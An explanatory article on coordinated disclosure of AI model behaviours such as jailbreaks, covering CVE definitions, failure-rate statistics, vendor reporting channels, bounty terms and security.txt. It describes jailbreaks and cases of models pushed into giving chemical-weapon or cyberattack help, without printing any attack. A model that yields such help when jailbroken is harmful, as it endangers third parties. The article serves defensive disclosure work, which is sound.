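# Reporting AI model behaviours that are known but unfixed: contacts, security.txt, embargoes and bounties

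## What is coordinated disclosure, and why do model behaviours fit it badly?

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a weakness in software tells its maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details become public on an agreed date or when a deadline passes. The practice developed in software security over about thirty years. AI developers and outside researchers now use it for AI models too, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

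Coordinated disclosure works well enough for weaknesses in the ordinary software around a model, such as a login page that shows one customer another customer's conversations. It works badly for weaknesses in the model's own behaviour, which are worth reporting but which it was not designed to handle. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often put separate filters around them. An input that gets a model past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks exploit a kind of weakness that developers have known about for years and cannot remove with a patch, and several large developers do not treat jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Much the same is true of biased answers and dangerous advice.

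### The process, and the quarrel behind it

The process has three main parties. The finder discovers the weakness and wants to report it. The developer (called the "vendor" in software texts) made the product and can change it. A coordinator, which many cases don't need, passes reports between them and helps set the publication date. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University is one example.

Suppose a finder notices that a company's website shows one customer the invoices of another. The finder writes to the company with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the fault, and the company acknowledges the message. An engineer then triages the report by checking that the fault is real and deciding how urgent it is relative to other work. The company writes and tests a fix, the finder confirms that it works, and one or both of them publish an account so that others who run the software know to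 install the new version. Both sides keep the fault private until publication, and this period is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* uses slightly different names for the steps (discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, deployment) but lists them in the same order.

CERT/CC treats coordinated disclosure as a process rather than an event. The participants keep asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know it, until the answers are "nothing, and nobody". The invoice fault reaches that point within weeks or months, but a behaviour that nobody knows how to remove may never reach it.

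The process was a compromise between older practices. One was silence, which CERT/CC defines as keeping all information about the vulnerability private, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC notes that vendors may prefer this because it protects trade secrets or spares them bad press. A USENIX (1999) article objected that the honest finder is often not the first, and that attackers may have had a working exploit for months or years before anyone told the vendor. Exploits had also surfaced between the private report and the patch, so even a vendor that meant to act could leave its users exposed and uninformed.

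The opposite practice, full disclosure, meant publishing everything at once. Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, argued that secrecy denies people the information they need to judge their own risk and put pressure on vendors. He granted that attackers learn of the weakness at the same moment as everyone else, but thought the benefits usually outweighed this. CERT/CC is more worried about helping attackers, and warns that telling the public about a problem without offering any course of action can give them an advantage for as long as the problem stays open. Shepherd (2003) described almost a decade of heated debate that had still produced no accepted standard.

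In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors, under which finders accepted an embargo of a few months and then published. Finders can accept the delay, and vendors the eventual publication, because both expect a fix during the embargo. If no fix is coming, the original disagreement largely returns, because a long embargo starts to look like permanent silence and publication at the end of it looks like delayed full disclosure.

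### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard, incident

People use these four words loosely, and the choice of word often decides which team at a developer reads a report. The differences are easier to see in an invented case, where a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller when someone asks about it in a certain roundabout way.

If a user follows the chatbot's advice and falls ill, that is an incident, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Before anyone falls ill, the chatbot's tendency to give that advice is a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a vulnerability in exactly the same words as a hazard, and notes only that safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when they talk about threats to software.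 A flaw is the broadest of the four terms. It covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone breach an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, regardless of whether anyone meant harm or any harm has followed.

The earlier *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a disclosure process specifically for models and defines "flaw" more narrowly, as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The developer writes that scope, so listing the painkiller problem among the model's known limitations probably means it no longer counts as a flaw, even if the model hasn't changed. The problem still counts under the broader definition, which therefore suits known but unfixed behaviours better.

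"Vulnerability" also has a stricter sense, which is the one a finder is most likely to encounter. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns the identifiers that security teams use for publicly known weaknesses. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A second clause adds conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

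The painkiller answer reveals nobody's data, and the service stays up. One could argue that a wrong answer damages the integrity of the output, but the CVE Program also tells the organisations that issue its identifiers not to count behaviours without a security impact as vulnerabilities. Its examples of such an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, or some other breach of security policy. A dangerous dose and a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one group can both do serious harm, but neither gives an attacker more access to anything, so both fall outside the definition.

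A jailbreak is harder to classify. Its user gets something the developer meant to withhold, and the developer has a policy against it. But the CVE Program says that getting round "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule does not mention AI safeguards, but a filter that catches most harmful requests and misses some is hard to describe any other way. The rule makes exceptions where the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A finder with a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, might argue that it shows the filter is fundamentally ineffective. That argument is reasonable but may not succeed.

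The CVE Program forbids its numbering organisations to decide whether to issue an identifier solely on the type of technology, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. The organisations should issue identifiers whether or not a fix exists. Even products that no longer receive fixes get them, with a tag to say so. Software security therefore already has a way to record a weakness that will stay open, but most model behaviours don't qualify because the rules require a security impact.

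Practice has roughly followed the same line. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could point to only two CVE identifiers for machine-learning systems. One concerned an attack through a language model that let the attacker run code on someone else's machine, which is clearly a security impact. The other concerned an email filter made by Proofpoint, where the security impact was less clear. CERT/CC published a note about a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, but the weakness received no identifier.

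Opinion in the field is unsettled. When the programme's working group on AI asked its members which cases deserved an identifier, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes of the CVE Program (2025). The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from another meeting record the group's view that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which supplies AI software and so has an interest in the answer, goes further, holding that bias, memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs are statistical properties of models, not vulnerabilities, and that whoever builds the application must deal with them. This is a defensible reading of the definition, but it leaves open who should hear about a dangerous behaviour when no particular application is at fault.

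### Where learned behaviour strains the process

A security team may turn a report away because of these definitions. Even a team that wanted the report would have trouble putting it through the usual steps.

Model behaviours fit coordinated disclosure badly, first because they are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. An engineer who receives the invoice report can usually find the place in the code where a check is missing, and add it. An older CVE definition, reproduced in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, describes a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" whose remedy is expected to involve changes to code. But no programmer wrote a line of code that makes a model recommend a dangerous dose. That tendency is somewhere in the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that are set by training and determine its output. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,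 observed that because data shape these models rather than a programmer's logic, their weaknesses are often hard to pin down and may still be easy to exploit. Cattell and colleagues list the available remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, though the last is barely a repair.

It is also harder to tell exactly what a developer has fixed in a model than in ordinary software. A class is a general kind of weakness, and an instance is one working example of it. Buffer overflows, where a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, are a class that has existed for decades, and nobody refuses a report of one because the class is old. A developer can close a single buffer overflow completely and show that it has done so. With a jailbreak, the developer may block the exact wording in the report but leave a slightly different wording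 that works just as well. It is hard to say whether the second wording is a new weakness or the old one. The CVE Program leaves much the same question to judgement when an ordinary software fix turns out to be incomplete.

Cattell and colleagues use spam filters as an example. A report that a filter let through one unwanted email is of little use, since users and vendor alike expect a few mistakes. Even a report of thousands of missed emails may not change much. A report becomes valuable when it sets out an easy way to get past the filter, because it then describes something closer to the whole class of failures. Reporting a single bad answer from a chatbot is like reporting one missed spam email, except that some answers are bad enough to matter even once.

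#### Behaviours that appear only some of the time

The invoice fault appears every time someone opens the wrong page. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring a safe answer now and a dangerous one a minute later. If a behaviour appears with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing it altogether in $n$ attempts is

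$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the chatbot recommends the dangerous dose in 5% of attempts, and an engineer at the developer runs the finder's question 20 times. The chance that all 20 answers are fine is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so even a careful engineer will see nothing wrong more than a third of the time and may close the report. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 attempts, or 299 for a behaviour that appears 1% of the time. At the 5% rate, if 100,000 people ask the chatbot that question, about 5,000 of them will still get the dangerous dose.

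So a report has to state the rate and the number of trials, not just that the model "sometimes does this". A finder who saw the behaviour once in 20 attempts has measured a rate of 5%, but by the standard 95% confidence interval the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Five times in 100 attempts is also 5%, but the range shrinks to roughly 2% to 11%, which is narrow enough for a developer to plan around.

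The same arithmetic applies after a fix. Suppose the developer changes something, the finder tries the question 20 more times and all the answers are fine. If the failure rate were still 5%, that would happen 36% of the time. If the change had cut the rate to 1%, it would happen 82% of the time. Twenty clean answers are therefore weak evidence of improvement and poor evidence that the behaviour has gone.

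All of this assumes that the finder and the engineer are testing the same thing, which is often untrue.

#### Versions, rivals and released weights

Most people reach a commercial model through a website or an online interface that the developer runs. Cattell and colleagues note that users of such services often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed. The developer may also replace the model between a finder's test and their report. A model's name alone may not identify what the finder tested. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several families and versions and modes such as extended thinking, and which people can use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them that they need the version and the means of access to act, but most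 reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

When the behaviour stops, the cause may be a real fix, a version change made for other reasons, or chance. The behaviour can also come back. Cattell and colleagues warn that solving a problem in one version of a model does not guarantee that later versions will be free of it, and they want developers to keep the examples from accepted reports and retest them periodically. That seems right, and it suggests that a closed report gives less assurance of a fix for a model than for a program.

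Model behaviours also fit coordinated disclosure badly because the same flaw can affect rival products. The invoice fault belongs to one company, but a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may well work on its competitors' models, even though the companies have never shared code. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to write to each affected developer separately. Under the CVE system, products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier, and products that do not should normally each get their own. A transferable jailbreak, if it qualified at all, would therefore get several entries, though any user would call it the same trick. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems, not bugs that belong to a single vendor.

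More parties also make the embargo weaker. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the number of parties grows and the embargo gets longer, and that if one person can find a weakness, somebody else can too. The last warning applies especially to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if other people can assemble it from public techniques, and the USENIX complaint of 1999 applies to such secrets almost word for word.

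A developer that hosts its own model has an advantage over ordinary software vendors because it deploys its own fixes. CERT/CC lists the deployer, who has to install the fix, as a separate role, and many software weaknesses stay dangerous long after publication because deployers are slow. The developer of a hosted model can change a filter and protect every user the same day.

Developers lose that advantage when they publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run. They cannot recall the copies or make anyone switch to a better version, and people who want the dangerous behaviour have reason to keep the old one. Users can also train their copies further, and *Policy Pulse* points out that disclosure programmes now have to account for modified versions that no developer controls. The newsletter also cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from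 April 2026, only about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. An embargo can still give the developer time to warn people and prepare the next release, but it cannot lead to a fix for copies already in circulation.

### Three meanings of "unfixed"

An outside finder can retry a behaviour and see that it still works, but can't tell from this why it hasn't been fixed. The reason affects what the finder can sensibly do next.

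A behaviour may be unfixed because the developer has accepted the report and has a remedy in mind but is still working on it. This is the usual situation in software disclosure, and an ordinary embargo suits it, but the work may take much longer than a software patch. In their guidance on what developers should publish about their systems, Cattell and colleagues allow for known flaws that are being worked on but "may take several years to resolve".

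The behaviour may not be fixable with present methods. Cattell and colleagues treat fundamental flaws separately in the same published account. A longer embargo won't produce a fix for such a flaw, but it may give time to add a filter that makes the behaviour harder to reach, or to warn businesses that rely on the model. Any statement that a behaviour is not fixable also needs a date, because methods change.

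The developer may also have declined to fix the behaviour. In one of Cattell and colleagues' sample statements, the vendor of a malware detector with a known weakness to compressed files has "no plans to build mitigations". Another covers a language model that comes with no protections, so attacks on its instructions are out of scope. Declining can be reasonable. The same authors mention the French developer Mistral, which released a model for other companies to adapt and build into larger systems, where safeguards might fit better. But if no fix is coming, the only reason for the finder to stay quiet is the hope that attackers will not discover the behaviour themselves.

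Developers do not always say which of the three they mean, and the categories overlap. Cattell and colleagues, for example, let a developer rule out of scope any acknowledged problem that it has "no intent or ability to resolve" within a year, which combines "will not" and "cannot". Often the developer could probably reduce the behaviour, but only by spending money or making the model refuse more harmless requests, and has decided that this isn't worth it. That is a decision to decline, even when the developer describes it as a technical limit. A finder who gets the answer "known issue" should ask which kind it is, because the reply affects how long to wait and whether waiting will achieve anything.

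### Do jailbreaks need long-term research?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies that learn of a jailbreak can usually implement a fix, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They disagree with Google, which they say does not think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google's argument were right, most jailbreaks would belong in the "not fixable" group, and reporting them privately would be largely pointless.

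Google's claim has some support. If the fault lies in what a model has learned, no one can write a patch that ends jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves say that researchers keep finding universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models, and that a recent one got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to help with cyberattacks. If a few examples were enough to fix the whole problem, the developers with the most money and motive would presumably have fixed it by now.

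Google's claim is plausible if "class" means all jailbreaks, but in the reply it means a much smaller group of inputs that all rely on one trick. A filter can learn to recognise that group without any change to the model behind it. Cattell and colleagues describe the same arrangement for hate speech, in which a language model can produce it but a separate detector stops it from reaching the user. The developer should admit the weakness when describing the model, and can truthfully say that the system as a whole blocks the result. Adding such a block does not require a long research programme, but someone does have to send in the examples.

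The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute seem to take a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses could be useful, much as vulnerability disclosure has helped ordinary software.

The reply has limits too. A filter does nothing for open weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. It does little for a biased hiring tool, because each answer can look fine on its own and the bias shows only across many of them. A filter broad enough to catch a family of jailbreaks may also block innocent questions that resemble them, and the developer has to decide how many wrongly blocked questions to tolerate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also make the claim about "a few examples" only in a parenthesis, without measurements to support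 it.

Even so, Google's argument does not support its conclusion. The general problem needs years of research, which is a reason to fund that research but not to turn away a report that might let an engineer block one family this week. Similarly, the long history of buffer overflows is no reason to ignore the latest one. It would help most to know how long a block on one family lasts before somebody finds a wording that gets round it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not give that figure.

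## Which developers publish a reporting channel, and what does it accept?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel. Nearly all the large model developers accept security reports, but most direct jailbreak reports to a separate mailbox or feedback form and make few promises about what happens next.

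### The Edinburgh study of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh started with product lists in nine AI-related categories, which the market research firm Gartner maintains for corporate buyers, and merged them so that each company appeared once. Their "vendors" include companies that build applications on somebody else's model as well as developers who train models, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website.

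A search for reporting policies at 264 vendors found 168. It covered security.txt files, three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr), the open web and each company's own site. Some of the other 96 companies may have a channel that the search missed, but someone trying to report a problem would probably miss it too. About 40% of the 264 run a bug bounty, and 16% run an unpaid disclosure programme. Another 21 companies give only an email address or similar contact.

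Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mention AI weaknesses. Researchers split the relevant text of these vendors' policies into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. Two researchers independently sorted the same random 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one of them then sorted the rest.

The 36% figure understates how many model developers have a reporting channel. Only 8% of companies that provide models had none, and about half mentioned AI weaknesses or listed AI products as open to testing. Data science and machine learning platforms pulled the average down, since 68% of them had no channel. Someone who finds a chatbot misbehaving can therefore usually find a channel, but whether it will accept the report is less certain.

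#### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies put each kind of finding in or out of scope. The kinds include prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions that make it do something its operator did not intend; model extraction, which means copying a model's abilities by sending it many queries; and adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model give a wrong result.

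| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the few policies that mention the issue, not of all 264 vendors. The 27% for jailbreaks is three out of eleven, so the figure would move by nine points if one vendor changed its position. Those three vendors are about 1% of the whole sample, though most of the others have said nothing about jailbreaks. The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucinations, but the count is one out of seven, or 14%, as the text later reports. For harmful output, the counts support the summary's 45%, but one passage gives 42%.

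The numbers are small, but the order of the rows is believable. Vendors accepted 29 of the 32 findings that they could describe as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. A finder whose jailbreak also exposes data or triggers an action the user had no right to take should therefore put that at the top of the report. This won't help with a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text.

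In explaining why they excluded findings, eight vendors said that the finding had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and four that the risk was low. Only two said that no patch was possible, which is the reason one might expect for known but unfixed behaviours. Judging by these reasons, most exclusions rest on a view about harm, which a finder can dispute with evidence.

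Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair point about an insulting answer the user worked to get, but instructions for a weapon put other people at risk.

#### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the 264 vendors as "proactive", 115 as "silent" and 103 as "restrictive". Of the restrictive vendors, 96 are the companies with no channel. Only seven refuse AI reports outright, including Tripadvisor, which declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

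A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still act on a report of an AI weakness. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy, yet it patched a weakness that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 vendors with such policies host their programmes on platforms whose forms list AI weaknesses, so a finder can submit one without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

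Of the 46 proactive vendors, nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Twenty-nine only add AI products or weaknesses to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, keep AI issues out of the main programme and offer a separate, unpaid route. A proactive vendor may therefore still reject a jailbreak report. The categories are also slightly imprecise, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse outright add up to 53, but only 48 vendors are said to have policies that mention AI.

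#### Policies compared with incidents

The study also compared the policies with reported incidents. It took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which journalists, users and researchers contribute, and linked about 320 of them to 47 vendors in the sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of those, and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those concerning misinformation, which it put "strictly out of scope".

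Part of this gap probably arises because the database relies heavily on press reports. A false answer from a famous chatbot makes news, whereas a company can fix a data leak quietly. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend only that vendors track harmful content through dedicated safety reporting, not that they add it to their bounty programmes. The figures don't seem to support a stronger recommendation.

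The paper also presents the opposing case fairly. On this view, AI has raised expectations about preventing harm more than it has created a new kind of security weakness. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison works for abusive letters, where the software adds little, but it works less well when the model supplies knowledge that the user didn't have.

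#### What happens after a report arrives

The study cannot show whether vendors answer reports. It is based on their policies, not on test reports or interviews with finders, and it leaves finders' experiences to later research. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others, but nobody has checked whether the vendors keep to it. Ten vendors run invitation-only programmes whose scope could not be checked, and others may deal with AI weaknesses through internal testing.

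The policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, most of them from 2023 onwards. Their findings about any one company may already be out of date, so the large developers are worth checking one by one.

### Where the large developers send jailbreak reports

OpenAI handles ordinary security weaknesses under its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its separate policy on CVE identifiers, and encourages finders to report them through "dedicated channels". In July 2024 the channel was a model-behaviour feedback form. OpenAI paid nothing for reports sent through the form, but extended safe harbour to model research that followed its rules. Finders should check that the form is still the right place before using it. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks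 from its *Safety Bug Bounty*, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers apply to join.

In the May 2026 rules of its security bounty on HackerOne, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to report them to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com with enough detail to reproduce the problem. An older post, *Model Safety Bug Bounty*, gives usersafety@anthropic.com instead. Anthropic has also closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs those reports to the bounty. Old links are therefore unreliable, and the address in the 2026 rules is the safer choice.

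Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak that yields help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone can write to Anthropic's mailbox, so the claim is too strong if taken literally, but doing so may not be safe because it is unclear which of Anthropic's promises cover the mailbox. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to take no legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Those promises apply to vulnerabilities reported under the policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope.

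Anthropic's terms for publishing are unclear when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models. Anthropic supports publication if the finder agrees the timing with it, and asks finders to tell no third party about a weakness until it confirms in writing that they may. It also promises never to restrict them from reporting similar weaknesses to other organisations. These terms are compatible for a coding error at a single company, but if a jailbreak works on three companies' models, a finder can hardly describe a rival's weakness without describing Anthropic's. Anthropic probably allows such reports, because in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it asks finders to send a separate report to every organisation affected. A careful finder would still mention in the first email that the other developers are also being sent reports.

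Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google says that security vulnerabilities require a fix, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against exploitation at scale. Jailbreaks fit this description well, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), the programme excludes them and accepts prompt attacks, extraction of training data and model theft. Google relies on the feedback buttons and forms inside its products for jailbreak reports.

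In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's bounties cover only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content. One reason Meta gives in its policy, according to Piao and colleagues, is that some findings cannot "consistently be reproduced". Reporting the failure rate and the number of trials partly answers that objection.

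Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI. It changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the Edinburgh sample, mostly to refine how it grades and pays for findings. Its definition of adversarial perturbation requires a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", so a behaviour that appears in one attempt out of twenty seems to fall outside the definition, however harmful it is.

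Outside the United States, Piao and colleagues class the Chinese developer Huawei as a silent vendor because it takes security reports under a policy that does not mention AI. Their European examples are companies that use AI in consumer services. Skyscanner, the British travel search company, gives finders a sample query for testing its AI for bias, but classes some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Skroutz, a Greek shopping site, puts its chatbot out of scope.

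### What happened to reports at xAI and Google

A published address is of limited use if nobody replies. The evidence on this is thin, and what there is comes from finders.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the rules of its bounty programme put "model issues" out of scope and direct them to safety@x.ai. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By his account he got an automated response and nothing else, and he published that account ten months later, in August 2026.

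This was a single report, and his account doesn't include xAI's side or say whether the jailbreak still worked afterwards. Someone at xAI may have read the message and blocked the technique without replying. That would be better for the public but not much better for the finder, who still couldn't tell whether the danger had passed and it was safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the developer knew of the risk, which someone suing it could later use to argue negligence. The incentive is real, but they offer no evidence that it explains xAI's silence, and outsiders can't tell whether the cause is instead a lack of staff to answer reports.

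They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Their reports got no acknowledgement, and they had no way to follow up. Another form lets a user report an answer as unlawful in their country, with a warning that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

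Both authors are campaigning for better reporting channels, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they are not neutral. But anyone with a Google account can check most of their claims about the forms, so those claims are stronger evidence than the story about the mailbox.

Their complaint is right about jailbreaks, because the thumbs-down records a single instance and not the whole class. It is probably adequate for one strange answer, and Google might notice a pattern if enough people click it. The legal form doesn't suit harmful answers that are lawful. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose of a painkiller may break no law, so the user would have nothing to write in the box.

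### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has one unpaid channel on much better terms, a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help attack computer systems. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government forced it to suspend the model. *Redeploying Fable 5*, published by Anthropic, announced that the model would return on 1 July 2026.

Under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks in its announcement but does not set out these terms there, so a finder should read the programme's current rules before sending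 anything.

Finders of this one kind of jailbreak are free to tell other developers, which is unclear for reports sent to the general mailbox. The term about timing is less clear. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave report it, the term sets no date after which the finder may publish without Anthropic's agreement. This matters little if Anthropic can block the technique within days, but otherwise "coordinating the timing" could mean anything from notifying Anthropic before publication to waiting indefinitely.

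The programme is also narrow. It covers one model, and Anthropic lists what that model's cyber classifiers (the filters around it) should and should not stop. For example, they should stop requests to write ransomware or develop working exploits, but not web scraping, cheating in games or scams without malware, although other classifiers cover some of these. Anthropic does not mind if someone gets the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because it publishes those itself.

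Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many fairly harmless requests, such as requests to scan publicly accessible systems, because they resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and its purpose is to let fewer dangerous requests through. Getting past one of these blocks does beat the safeguard, but Anthropic says it does not find that category of request highly concerning. A report will count for more if it shows the model doing something from the prohibited list.

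Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks that produce help with biological or chemical weapons is far more closed, with an application and a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over the model's cyber abilities and Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process. The timing fits, but Anthropic may simply have thought openness safer in cybersecurity than in biology. Security researchers have spent decades learning to publish findings about attacks without giving readers the means to carry them out, and biology has no equally settled practice.

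The split is awkward for universal jailbreaks, which may fall under both programmes. Someone who finds one through biology questions could test it on cyber requests and, if it works, submit it to the cyber programme on the open terms. Anthropic would then receive much the same information as through its biology bounty, but the finder would not have signed any agreement.

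## What does security.txt do, and what can it not do for a model report?

A security.txt file gives the address where an organisation wants to receive reports of security vulnerabilities. Checking for one takes a few seconds, so it is a sensible place to start. But the format has no field for whether the organisation accepts reports about model behaviour, so someone reporting a jailbreak can follow the file correctly and still write to the wrong team.

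### How the file works

*RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defined the security.txt format because people who found weaknesses often had nobody to tell. An older convention reserved the address "security@" at each organisation's domain for such reports, but it gave organisations no place to explain their rules, and many never set the mailbox up. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig tried 26 of these addresses at companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, for *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2025), and emails to 12 of them bounced.

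Under RFC 9116, an organisation puts a plain text file at /.well-known/security.txt on its website and serves it over an encrypted (https) connection. A finder can read the file by adding that path to the site's address in a browser. Some sites keep a file at the older location, /security.txt. If both exist, the finder should use the one under /.well-known/.

Each entry is a field name, a colon and a value, and only Contact and Expires are required. The example file below is for an invented developer, Example AI, which wants security reports and model behaviour reports sent to different places.

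```
# Security vulnerabilities in our website and apps
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
# Jailbreaks and dangerous or biased answers from our models
Contact: https://example.com/model-report
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:00Z
Encryption: https://example.com/pgp-key.txt
Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy
Acknowledgments: https://example.com/thanks
Preferred-Languages: en, fr
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
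```

The lines starting with # are comments for human readers. The first Contact line gives an email address for security reports, and the second gives a web form for model behaviour. A contact can also be a telephone number. The Expires line gives the date and time after which nobody should rely on the file, and Foudil and Shafranovich recommend setting it less than a year ahead.

The other fields are optional. Encryption links to a key for encrypting reports, which is worth using when the email contains a working jailbreak. Policy links to the developer's disclosure rules, and Acknowledgments to a page that thanks earlier finders. Preferred-Languages shows that Example AI accepts reports in English or French, with no preference between them. Without that line, a finder can assume English. Canonical gives the address where the file belongs, so a finder has reason to distrust a copy anywhere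 else. Example AI has left out Hiring, which links to security jobs.

The two Contact lines don't quite do what Example AI wants, because the order of contacts shows preference. An automated reporting tool will treat the web form as a second-choice address for security reports, to try if the email fails. Only the comments explain that the form has a different purpose, and a person will read them but a program will skip them.

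An organisation can also sign the file with OpenPGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the signed text includes the Canonical line, the signature also confirms where the file belongs. The finder still has to check that the key belongs to the organisation, and the key listed under Encryption may not be the one used to sign the file.

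### Limits that apply to any report

A security.txt file covers only the exact domain it is served from. The one at example.com does not cover chat.example.com, which would need its own. An organisation may also let the file apply to its products and services, which could include a model, but a finder has to read the policy to know.

The file gives no permission to test anything. Foudil and Shafranovich foresaw that researchers might treat its presence as an invitation, and that an organisation without one might think it had refused permission, but they reject both readings. Any permission has to come from the policy or another explicit statement.

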